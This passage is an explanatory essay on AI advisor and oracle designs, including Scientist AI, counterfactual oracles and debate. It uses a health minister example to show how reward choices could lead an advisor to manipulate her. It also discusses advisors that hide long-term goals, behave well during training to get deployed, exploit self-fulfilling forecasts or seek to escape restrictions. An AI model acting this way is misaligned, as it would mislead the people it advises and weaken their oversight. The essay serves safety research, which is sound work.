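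If the developers reward accuracy, the advisor reports 30 per cent. If they reward the minister's approval, it reports 10 per cent, because she was hoping for good news. If they reward preventing admissions, it reports 80 per cent, because that figure is most likely to make her close the schools.

A rule against false statements would not fix this, because the advisor could still mislead her by choosing which true facts to report, as in the example of the ten trials.

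The developers might blame their narrow measure of success, which ignores lost schooling. Suppose they include it, and count the schooling lost by closing schools as equal to 1,400 admissions. Closing is now worth −400, so the three messages score −20, −80 and −360. The advisor now plays down the danger instead of exaggerating it, so the more complete measure has changed what the advisor gets the minister to do without making the advisor honest.

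If the measure included everything the minister cared about, the advisor would at least be manipulating her for her own good. But someone would have to write down all her values first, which the advisor design was meant to avoid.

Even Google Maps might not stay a simple tool. A contributor to *Superintelligence 16* imagines a version that learns to reduce traffic jams by sending different drivers along different roads. Each driver sees only a suggestion, but the service selects it partly for its effect on other drivers. If the service counted only drivers who arrived, it could learn to favour a road with many accidents.

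### Acting through the person who listens

With outcome rewards, the score of a message *m* is

$$R(m)=P(\text{close}\mid m)\,V(\text{close})+P(\text{open}\mid m)\,V(\text{open})$$

where *V* is the value of each decision according to the developers' measure. The message affects the score only by changing the probability that the minister closes the schools. The truth about the strain helps to determine which decision has the higher value, but once the advisor has worked that out, an honest message has an advantage only if it happens to be the most persuasive.

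An agent connected to the ministry's computers would use the same formula, with commands in place of messages. Its command to close the schools might work 99 per cent of the time, while the alarming message works 90 per cent of the time. Both systems choose what to send by predicting the results, so the advisor is acting through the minister. Another contributor to *Superintelligence 16* uses the phrase "moonlighting as a sovereign" for an oracle that chooses its answers this way.

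The minister's freedom to refuse still has some value, because she may remember an earlier false alarm or ask a doctor who disagrees. But an advisor with a better model of the minister could anticipate many of her objections and choose a message that avoids them.

One proposed solution is to have the system choose its advice without predicting how the listener will react. In a design that a contributor to *Superintelligence 16* calls "Ivory Tower AI", the minister asks what her ministry could do to keep admissions below 5,000. The system makes a plan as if it could decide what every official does, then writes the plan out by fixed rules. Because it never predicts the effect of its own message, it can't choose the message for that effect. The contributor admits that neither the planning assumption nor the writing rules would be easy to specify. The plan may also be poor if it relies on officials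 doing things they never would.

The plan itself can also be dangerous, even if the system describes it honestly, because the system may have searched for it using a badly chosen *P*. If the minister asks for the surest way to reduce hospital admissions, the best-scoring plan could be to turn patients away. She would notice that harm, but she could miss one in a plan with hundreds of steps. This could happen even if the advisor had no aim of its own, so the minister's protection would depend on the third premise, her ability to recognise bad advice.

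### Rewards and learned aims

Rewarding accuracy looks like the best of the three choices, but a prediction can make itself come true. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also lists the worries that an oracle might steer its users towards easy, useless questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. These worries apply mainly to a system whose reward depends on many answers over time. If training scores each answer separately, an advisor gains nothing on one question by making later ones easier.

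Most current AI assistants are closer to the approval case. Developers first train a language model to predict human text. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, do not consider the model goal-directed at this stage, although a user can prompt it into goal-directed behaviour by describing a character with goals. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model itself more goal-directed.

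However, the reward doesn't fully determine what a system learns to pursue. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the intended one but behaves as intended throughout training and testing, so the difference shows only later. Suppose the forecasts published by public health agencies were accurate in every training example. An advisor that learned to match the agencies would score as well as one that learned to be accurate, and the developers would find out which one they had only when the agencies made a mistake.

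A worse possibility is that the advisor learns some long-term goal and answers accurately in training so that it will be deployed. Accurate answers would then not be evidence that it lacks such a goal. Developers could look for signs of the goal in the reasoning that many models write out before answering. But in 2026 this reasoning became a less dependable guide to what a model is doing, as the UK AI Security Institute reported that December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

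It is hard to say how likely an advisor trained only on accuracy is to develop aims of its own. Such aims don't help it answer questions better, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce them. But if networks with and without such aims would score equally well, a good score doesn't show developers which kind they have.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different way to build an AI system without giving it a goal for the world. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer, after long thought, would rate each action it could take, and it takes the one with the highest estimated rating. It doesn't score the results itself, so any concern for long-term consequences has to come from the overseer's judgement.

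Christiano's agent sounds like an advisor rewarded for approval, but the two would send the minister different messages. She gives the 10 per cent message a 9 because she doesn't know that the real estimate is 30. An overseer who knew the estimate and understood why she liked the message would presumably rate it low, and Christiano's agent aims for the overseer's rating. In practice, though, it has to learn to predict considered ratings from the ones people actually give, which may be hasty or poorly informed.

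An approval-directed agent also need not be an advisor. It could order vaccine or close the schools without asking if it predicted that the overseer would approve. If it is safer than an ordinary agent, that is because of how it selects actions.

The method depends on an overseer who can understand the options. If a superintelligent system proposed a message whose effects no human could foresee, the overseer might rate it wrongly even after long thought. Christiano suggested that overseers could evaluate actions with help from other approval-directed systems, starting with weak ones and working up to stronger ones. The final rating would then depend on those systems' advice, so the overseer would need some reason to trust them too.

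### Microscope AI

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has described a proposal called microscope AI, which builds on ideas from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a network to make predictions, then study its internal workings to find out what it has learned about the world. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions, without asking the network for advice.

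For example, a network that predicts the spread of the virus might have an internal signal that rises whenever two schools share a bus company. The minister's scientists could notice the signal, test whether buses spread the virus, and explain their findings to the minister themselves. An AI advisor might have told her about the buses directly, but it would also have chosen how to tell her.

This removes the most direct way for a system to influence the minister, but it requires far better tools for reading neural networks than an advisor does. A network may predict the epidemic through thousands of small interactions that don't correspond to any idea a scientist would recognise. The scientists also need some assurance that the network isn't itself searching for ways to achieve something, so in Hubinger's version they use the same tools to check for that. The research is also slow, and a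 minister who has to decide by Friday may not be able to wait for it.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues have made the most detailed recent proposal for an AI system that answers questions without having goals. They call the system Scientist AI. Of the designs considered here, it is the closest to the advisor in the second premise.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to the agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. They think that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, is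 designed to have no goals, and has very few affordances in case the attempt to exclude goals fails.

On one fairly precise account of what counts as having a preference, a chess program has one because it treats winning as better than losing, although nothing in the rules of chess makes white's victory better than black's. A program that learns to sort pictures by estimating the probability of each label does not have a preference, because the data determine what it should answer. It would have one if its programmers weighted mistakes about one label twice as heavily as mistakes about another.

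Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each a weight based on how well it explains the data and how simple it is. If *T* is a theory, *D* is the data and *ℓ(T)* is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, the weight is

$$P(T\mid D)\;\propto\;2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D\mid T)$$

If two theories explain the data equally well and one is three bits longer, it gets an eighth of the weight.

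The inference machine answers questions. The user supplies a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and the machine estimates the probability that *Y* is correct by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T)$$

Suppose the minister asks whether closing the schools would halve hospital admissions within a month. One theory, with a weight of 60 per cent, is that the virus spreads mainly in classrooms, in which case the chance is 90 per cent. The other, with a weight of 40 per cent, is that it spreads mainly at home, in which case the chance is 20 per cent. The correct answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 per cent.

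Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training can settle on one theory when several fit the data equally well. A system that settled on the classroom theory would tell the minister 90 per cent without indicating that it might be wrong. To avoid this, they propose training methods that generate theories in proportion to their probability instead of searching for a single best one.

They also want the system to distinguish between what people write and what is true. If a regional governor writes that the hospitals have plenty of beds, a language model learns that this is the kind of thing governors write. Scientist AI would treat the statement as an observation whose possible causes include the actual number of beds and the governor's wish to look competent. Someone who asks about the beds should then get an answer about the actual number, whereas a system that imitates people might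 repeat the governor's claim.

### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

Their main argument is that the two formulas leave the machine no choice about its answers. Given the data and a way of measuring simplicity, each question has one correct probability. A perfectly trained inference machine can't report 80 per cent to alarm the minister, because its training has a single best solution, which gives 62 per cent. Pursuing a goal also requires a lasting record of which outcome to prefer, and the machine is meant to answer each question without carrying anything over from the last.

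The training is meant to keep the system apart from the world it describes. The inference machine would do much of its practice on imaginary cases that the world model generates, so it would not learn by trying answers on people and seeing how they react. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human players, improved by playing games generated from the rules.

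Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But they expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer, because it brings the system's answers closer to the correct probabilities.

In the short term, they plan to adapt an existing leading model to estimate how likely a requested action is to cause harm, and to use these estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. In the long term, they plan to train a new system from scratch, so that it does not inherit habits from imitating people or seeking their approval. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the approach.

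### Objections to Scientist AI

The argument that there is nothing to choose applies only to a perfectly trained system, and no real system will be perfectly trained. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose to report a margin of error with each probability. A margin of error shows how far an answer may be from the truth, but not whether the errors tend to favour one kind of decision. If the minister closes schools whenever the risk exceeds 50 per cent, a system that consistently reports 51 when the right answer is 49 could change her policy while staying well within a reasonable margin.

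A consistent lean like this would need a cause, and Scientist AI's training is designed not to create one. That makes it a better candidate for an advisor without aims of its own than a system trained on approval, which has such a cause built into its training. The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical, because researchers have tried the proposed methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for fairly small networks.

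The system may also never think of the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start with all existing scientific theories, but nobody could be sure that a better one wasn't missing. The minister might then get a confident answer based on two theories when the virus actually spreads through the water supply.

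*Superintelligence 15* quotes an older objection by Yudkowsky that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including which information to gather and which ideas to pursue. Bostrom worried that a sufficiently powerful search might include a plan for managing the search itself, and that this plan could begin with acquiring more computers.

The system does seem to need to make choices, but it doesn't follow that it must care about the outside world. Google Maps also chooses which roads to examine first, but its search never extends to building new ones. The worry is more serious for a system that can write programs, run experiments and decide how long to keep working. Bengio and colleagues want their system to design experiments and spend extra time reasoning about hard questions, and they accept that agency could emerge in unexpected ways.

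People could also deliberately turn the system into an agent by asking what someone should do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could block questions or answers that carry too high a risk of harm, though they stress that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

A minister who follows her AI advisor's answer every morning and reports the results every evening forms a loop with it, much like the loop an autonomous agent runs. This is how the advisor design is supposed to work, because she supplies the goal and can stop asking. But it means that an advisor without goals can be part of a very effective agent, and that a program could take the minister's place.

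Finally, to turn probabilities into advice, someone or something has to choose which of the thousands of policies the minister could ask about are covered in the answers that reach her desk. As a partial solution, Bengio and colleagues propose that their system look for short explanations that reduce its own uncertainty about an answer, so it would select them for their effect on the estimate rather than on the reader. But if the ministry found these explanations too dry and used an ordinary chatbot to turn them into a briefing, the chatbot would choose the words, with whatever aims it had picked up from seeking approval.

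## Designs that limit what an advisor can gain by misleading

Developers may never be sure that an advisor has no aims of its own, but they can try to design the system so that an advisor with a hidden aim gains nothing by misleading the human decision-maker, or has no means of doing so. Researchers usually assume that the advisor has such an aim and would mislead people to achieve it, then look for rules that would still work.

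### Predictions that make themselves true

Rewarding accuracy can fail when the forecast affects the outcome. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because somebody made it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a highly trusted oracle that people ask about the stock market. If it forecasts a fall, investors may sell and push prices down.

Suppose the minister's advisor publishes its forecasts and is rewarded for accuracy. The minister asks whether pharmacies will run out of a fever medicine next month. With no forecast, the chance is 10 per cent. If the advisor forecasts 5 per cent, people relax and buy less, and the chance becomes 5 per cent. If it forecasts 98 per cent, families stockpile, and the chance becomes 98 per cent.

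Both forecasts are correct, but the alarming one earns a higher reward. Its expected squared error is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.020, compared with 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, for the calm one. Because the shortage is easier to predict, an advisor that pursues only accuracy will announce it and so cause it, even if the advisor has no interest in medicine. In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues concede that even a pure predictor could end up choosing freely among self-fulfilling prophecies.

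### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an oracle that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would most like to be free of its restrictions, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to free it. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the answer would remove its reason to give that one, but also its reason to give a useful one. Their solution works as follows:

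1. The minister asks about something she can measure later, and the oracle records an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does with some small probability, say 1 in 100.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down. Only then does the minister read the answer.

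The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where *F* is the quantity she asked about and *o* is the oracle's answer. *I_E* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a score that is highest on average when the forecaster reports the true expected value. The negative of the squared error is one example.

The oracle chooses its answer without information about whether an erasure will follow. It can receive a reward only if one does, and in that case its answer can't influence the outcome because nobody sees it. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the forecast.

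For the fever medicine, that is 10 per cent, with an expected error of 0.09. If the oracle forecast 98 per cent instead, its expected error after an erasure would be about 0.86. The alarming forecast would still cause a shortage in the 99 cases out of 100 where people read it, but the oracle would gain nothing from those shortages.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned its original profit, which ranged from 0 to 25 across the companies. If people saw the forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from the erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero.

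The network's forecasts were still wrong when people read them. It forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast, and the company then earned 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast was 10.5, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The design deliberately does not reward the network for finding that number, but investors who relied on its forecasts would have been consistently wrong.

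### What a counterfactual oracle can answer

The oracle can give answers of any length, and the minister can ask several questions at once. But after an erasure, an automated system must be able to score every answer. This rules out questions such as whether a policy is fair.

It also makes questions about new policies burdensome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is informative only if people test the treatment after an erasure. If the minister asks what would happen if she closed the schools, she has to close them whenever the device erases the answer, without the forecast she wanted before deciding.

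She also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicted that she would, it would forecast a world in which she reads the second oracle's answer, and the two could again produce a self-fulfilling prediction. A commenter on a later post pointed out that this could happen by accident. If two ministries each run a counterfactual oracle and erase answers at different times, each oracle learns from a world that the other's forecasts have influenced.

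Heitzig (2026) raises the more basic objection, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, that the assumption that nobody reads the answer becomes false once the minister has read it, so the answer describes a situation other than the one she is in. A forecast of what hospital admissions would be if nobody saw the forecast is still a useful warning, but it is much less useful for deciding how many beds to prepare after she publishes it.

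Heitzig would let the oracle's answer influence the world but not let the oracle choose among self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10, 80 or 90 per cent would make that number true, so an oracle that picked one would be choosing the startup's chance of success. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, which it selects by a mathematical rule fixed in advance.

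In a simple version, the set is a range from the chance with no answer to the number the answers would settle on if people kept asking. With no answer, the founder's chance is 40 per cent. Hearing 40 would lower it to about 31, hearing 31 would then lower it to about 23, and it would eventually settle at 10. The oracle reports 10 to 40 per cent, as long as people don't react to a range more extremely than they would to the numbers in it. This range leaves out the two optimistic answers. A version that includes every self-fulfilling answer reports 10 to 90 per cent, which favours none of them but would hardly help her decide whether to quit her job.

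Competition is another possible remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several predictors forecast what would happen under each option, and scores them so that one gains only what the others lose. A predictor that steered people towards an easily predicted outcome would gain no advantage, because its rivals could predict that outcome just as easily. The result assumes that all the predictors have the same information, and the experiment used only a toy environment.

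### What the reward can't guarantee

In 2019 the researcher Wei Dai restated the design as ordinary machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In this version, an erasure means that the oracle trains on that question. The oracle can't predict which questions it will train on, so it can't behave well in training and differently in use.

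This is an advantage over testing an advisor before release, since a capable system might recognise the test. But a random sample can miss rare failures. If the oracle answers 10,000 questions and one answer is disastrous, there is a 1 in 100 chance that an erasure catches it and a 99 in 100 chance that the minister reads it.

Dai also thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call the design safe. For example, an oracle might foresee a hostile government taking over the scoring system and start giving answers that the government would reward. And training might produce an oracle that pursues something other than the reward, as with the advisor that learned to match the public health agencies. An oracle that valued its recorded score would look the same in training as one that valued real accuracy, as long as it had no chance to tamper with the record.

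*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops Scientist AI further, drawing partly on the counterfactual idea. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people read its answers. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate code picks one using written criteria that people can inspect.

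They also try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\times R$$

They sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

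Those numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training favours those errors. The second claim is harder to be sure of, since training could favour the errors indirectly through some trait that also improves the score. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, so it wouldn't protect a minister from poor data or the public from a cruel minister.

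### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People write a list of answers they are confident are safe, and the oracle can only pick one of them. In the most extreme case, it can answer only yes or no.

The minister might list five regions and ask where to send her spare ventilators. People read the answer, act on it, and reward the oracle after seeing the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward for questions like this, where the oracle picks from a list *L* and its choice turns out to rank *r*-th best:

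$$R=\frac{|L|-r}{|L|-1}$$

With five regions, the best choice earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

A person can judge the results, so this oracle can help with questions that no automated system could score. Suppose the minister wants to know which of several research projects to fund. If she funds only the oracle's choice, she has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding one of the others at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out in her judgement, which can be entirely subjective.

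However, people always read the answer, so self-fulfilling predictions are possible again. The oracle is most reliable when its answer doesn't affect which answer is best. It could identify which of three blood samples contains the new strain, because the samples don't change when the minister hears the answer. Asking which small vaccine company will attract the most investment next month would be a bad idea, because the oracle's answer may cause investors to favor the company it names.

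A short list of allowed answers also doesn't make the minister's decision safe. If she asks whether to close every hospital to new patients, a one-word "yes" could lead her to make a harmful decision. The list keeps the oracle from slipping persuasive arguments or hidden instructions into its reply, but the people who write the list still have to judge what would happen if she followed each answer. The list also prevents the oracle from suggesting anything they haven't thought of.

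Asking more questions can weaken the restriction. Suppose people think messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) are safe, but the minister's question has 1,024 possible answers. She could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. But if she can't check the first half until she has both, the two oracles might do better by jointly composing a 10-bit message, which is longer than people approved.

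Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each oracle to pursue only the reward for its next answer, and people to settle that reward before asking the next question. This is easy if results arrive in minutes, but the effects of closing schools take weeks to show up in hospital admissions, and the minister will probably have more questions before then.

### The best human advisor

In *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong lets the advisor write any message that a human might plausibly have written. He starts from the idea of a reduced-impact AI, which loses reward if a far more capable AI, examining the world decades later, could tell that the reduced-impact AI had ever been switched on.

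Any message from the AI would expose it, so Armstrong puts a human in the box with it. The human would be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, running fast enough to think for three weeks of its own time. If the AI sends no message, the human sends one. The AI can then avoid detection by writing exactly what the human would have written, but its advice will be no better than the human's.

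To get better advice, Armstrong makes an exception for one effect. Suppose people want investment advice that will earn them ten million dollars in a year. The human has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving advice that works, while the AI would almost certainly succeed. Success is therefore about 1,000 times more likely if the AI wrote the advice, so someone who began with even odds on who wrote it should, after seeing it work, put them at about 1,000 to 1 that it was the AI.

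Only about one in 1,000 humans in the box would succeed, so success would suggest that the AI was on, and a system trying to stay hidden would have to fail. Armstrong avoids this by taking success as given and considering only the other evidence that the AI was on. The AI then only has to look like the one human in 1,000 who succeeds. He suggests that its message should have at least a 0.01 per cent chance of coming from the human, and also make people rich. Such a message should be very unlikely to contain a hidden plan to take over the world, because humans given three weeks to write investment advice almost never include one.

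The minimum probability has to apply to the plan a message describes rather than to its exact wording. Even if one could guess each word of a 200-word message with 90 per cent confidence, the chance of guessing the whole message would be less than one in a billion. Somebody must therefore decide when two messages describe the same plan, and if a category of plans is too broad, a hidden instruction could fall inside it.

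One commenter described the probability as a dial that trades usefulness against risk. Suppose the minister needs enough vaccine by March, and these are the three plans available:

| Plan | Chance a human proposes it | Chance it works | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the usual supplier | 5 per cent | 20 per cent | None |
| Pool orders with a neighbouring country | 0.5 per cent | 60 per cent | Short delay to routine vaccines |
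| Outbid poorer countries for most of the world's supply | 0.02 per cent | 95 per cent | Severe outbreaks abroad |

The AI picks the permitted plan that is most likely to work. If the minimum is 1 per cent, it recommends the usual supplier. At 0.1 per cent it recommends pooling orders, and at 0.01 per cent it recommends outbidding everyone. A lower minimum gives it more plans to choose from, but the rule does not make it avoid plans that hurt people the goal does not cover. The commenter's example was a strategy that makes its user rich by causing a market crash.

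Another commenter asked why anyone should assume the human is safe, when people can also be hostile or careless. Armstrong answers that a human with three weeks is very unlikely to write a single message that starts a takeover of the universe, which is the kind of disaster that worries him most. This seems right, but the argument is much weaker for smaller disasters, which people cause fairly often on their own.

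The design also needs the probabilities people use to agree with the AI's own and with those of the imagined future AI that looks for traces. Armstrong acknowledges that the scheme may have problems if they disagree. Even if everything works, the minister gets the best advice that a very lucky human could give. That may be quite good, but it excludes ideas that only a superintelligence could have had.

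### A slightly smarter advisor

In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski, who study the theory of rational agents, proposed Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, a research programme for going beyond human-level advice in small steps. They have not yet worked out most of the mathematics.

1. Developers build an advisor slightly more capable than the decision-maker.
2. The decision-maker consults it under strict rules about what to ask and which advice to use. The rules should guarantee that, on average, using the advice doesn't leave her worse off.
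3. Developers train the advisor to give as much advice as possible that the rules allow her to use.
4. They record the pair's decisions and train a new system to imitate them.
5. The imitation becomes the new decision-maker and gets a slightly smarter advisor, and the process repeats.

Wyeth and Demski's plan derives from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal in which a person solves hard problems with help from several copies of an AI model, developers train a new model to imitate the result, and the process repeats. Their plan gets its extra ability from the new advisor rather than from copies working together.

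Wyeth's motivating thought is that he could probably take advice safely from an equally intelligent person who thinks 1.5 times as fast. Checking an idea is often easier than coming up with one, and he could ignore whatever he couldn't check. He doesn't think this holds for an advisor of unlimited intelligence, so the steps have to be small.

### When to assume the worst

Two gambles illustrate the rules. In the first, the decision-maker can take 6 dollars for certain or draw one of ten numbers at random. Each number is a coded message, and she wins 10 dollars if a particular digit of the original message is 1. She can't decode the messages, so as far as she knows each has an even chance of winning. The gamble is worth 5 dollars on average, so she should take the 6 dollars.

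Now the advisor decodes some of the numbers and shows her that they win. She can verify each one, because encoding a message is easy even though decoding it is hard. But she can't verify why the advisor showed her those numbers and not the others.

| Wins shown | Value if the other numbers all lose | Value if the others have even chances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Five | 5 dollars | 7.50 dollars |
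| Seven | 7 dollars | 8.50 dollars |

If the advisor shows her seven wins, she should gamble. Even if the other three numbers lose, the gamble is worth 7 dollars, so she doesn't need to trust the advisor. Five wins are not enough, because the advisor may have decoded all ten numbers and hidden five losers, making the gamble worth only 5 dollars. Wyeth and Demski's rule is to assume the worst about anything the advisor could have worked out and not revealed.

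A less cautious person might try to estimate how likely the advisor is to be honest. Suppose an honest advisor decodes five numbers at random and shows them all, while a dishonest one decodes all ten and shows only the winners. The honest one would show five wins and no losses about 3 per cent of the time, and the dishonest one about 25 per cent of the time. Five wins are therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, and she should gamble only if she was already more than 84 per cent sure that the advisor was honest. If she assumes the worst instead, she doesn't need that estimate, but it costs her 1.50 dollars on average whenever the advisor is honest.

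In the second gamble, five of the numbers use a code that is moderately hard to break, and the other five use one that the advisor almost certainly can't break. The advisor shows her that the first five all win. It can't be hiding bad news about the other five, because it doesn't know whether they win either. Their chances are still even, so the gamble is worth 5 dollars plus half of 5 dollars, or 7.50, and she should take it. Assuming that the other five lose would cost her money and wouldn't protect her from being misled.

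The second gamble depends on knowing what the advisor can't compute. Wyeth later doubted that anyone could know this about a large language model, and added a note saying he no longer thinks the plan is workable as it stands. Developers can limit how long a model runs after receiving a question, but it may have done a huge amount of relevant calculation during training and stored the results. If the advisor had learned to break the second code, the other five numbers could all be losers, and the gamble would be worth 5 dollars again.

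For codes, this may be manageable, because people can generate fresh ones after training. The minister's questions are harder, because nobody can prove that a model trained on thousands of past epidemics couldn't have worked out how the next one will go. She would have to fall back on pessimism and ignore much of its good advice. Wyeth still thinks the plan is useful as a simplified problem that theorists might make progress on.

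### Which advice the rules would allow

In the strictest version, the decision-maker writes a mathematical statement and the advisor tries to prove or disprove it. A program checks the proof, and she learns only whether the check succeeded. She never reads the proof, so the advisor can't use it to influence her. This is close to an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers. The advisor can still mislead her by deliberately failing to prove certain statements, so the rules must specify which statements she asks about and in what order.

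The minister could use such an advisor to check that a schedule for moving ventilators meets every hospital's stated needs, but the advisor couldn't prove that people will obey a curfew. Wyeth hopes to relax the rules gradually to allow strong arguments that fall short of proof, but he leaves open how to do this safely.

A critic doubted that the central guarantee makes sense even in principle, because proving that advice won't harm someone requires a definition of harm, which depends on everything people value. The critic guessed that even the shortest description of human values would be as long as the human genome, nearly a gigabyte. Wyeth replied that nobody has to write the values down, because it is enough to prove that a decision-maker does no worse by her own standards, whatever they are, just as Good's theorem holds for any utility function.

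That reply works for the gambles, where the decision-maker knows exactly what could happen and how much she values each outcome. It works less well for the minister. Even if she knows what she wants, proving that closing the schools won't harm her by her own standards would require a reliable model of the whole country. Wyeth accepts this, and says he wants to learn which kinds of advice help people pursue their goals on average, rather than prove that every piece of advice will turn out well.

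Developers also need to keep the advisor only slightly smarter than the decision-maker. The plan relies on careful ability tests, but a system that keeps learning may become much better at a subject after the tests. In a follow-up, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth writes that he finds it very hard to imagine how to verify that an advisor in a box isn't smarter than expected. He proposes imitating a person directly instead of using an advisor, then running the imitation faster.

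### Whether imitation can keep up

Both of Wyeth's plans depend on imitation. If the imitation of the minister and her advisor picks up different goals, each later round starts from the wrong ones. The original plan relies on *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, in which Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction and explain why they think each one fails. Wyeth is less confident about today's methods. In the follow-up, he suspects that imitation by very large neural networks isn't safe by default, partly because predicting exactly what a person will do can require more intelligence than the person has.

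The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects that even if imitation were safe, it would lose something essential, the ability to keep learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he describes a program that starts by playing the video game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds by adjusting its own network. Developers could train a language model on a record of the whole process and then freeze it. Byrnes thinks the frozen model might imitate the player at a given stage, but would not go on improving as the player would. One has to run the learning algorithm itself to find out what a million more rounds of learning would produce.

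He thinks the same is true of people. A model might imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, but it couldn't reproduce the years Joe spends building a field that doesn't exist yet. This would be a serious problem for Wyeth and Demski, because the imitated pair is supposed to do original research, including research on how to take advice from the next advisor.

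Some readers disagreed, arguing that a model can write notes to itself as it works and that longer training might teach it to learn from them. Byrnes replied that notes don't help a reader who lacks the concepts to understand them. He predicts that a model trained on data with everything related to linear algebra removed could not make new progress in the field, even if it were then given textbooks on the subject. Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so the disagreement is mostly about what such models could do in principle.

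Wyeth answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should also learn, and in the same way that person does. He expects better algorithms to make this possible. Byrnes replied that the safety argument for pure imitation no longer applies if developers instead add a separate learning method with its own objective. He gave the example of a program trained to copy Pac-Man players who are kind to the ghosts. If the program then keeps learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

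## Judging between advisors who disagree

Designs that limit what an advisor can gain by misleading still leave gaps, so the health minister has to judge the advice for herself. The third premise is that she can tell good advice from harmful advice, which is doubtful if the advisor knows far more than she does. The most hopeful version gives her two advisors, each of which gains by exposing the other's mistakes. She then only has to decide which has the better argument.

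This idea relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check but perhaps half an hour to solve. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) gives the same principle as its motivation for using weak judges to supervise strong AI systems. But a plan for an epidemic is harder to check than a sudoku, which is correct if it obeys a short list of rules. The plan can fail in ways that nobody has listed, so checking it means ruling out harms that the minister may never have thought of, though a second advisor might.

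### Advisor games

Christiano's *Advisor games* turns the problem of judging between advisors who disagree into a test. In each round, a friendly advisor and an adversarial advisor each propose a decision. The friendly one wants the human judge to do well, and the adversarial one wants her to do badly. She doesn't know at the start which is which, but she can question both, and she has to accept one of the two proposals. A winning strategy is a friendly advisor and a procedure for the judge that together get good results however the adversarial advisor behaves.

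Christiano wants a win by the friendly advisor to show that its reasoning is understandable. He says the minister understands why a treatment is good if she can tell it from a bad one by comparing the explanations for each, before any patient takes either. By the same standard, a computer-vision program is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

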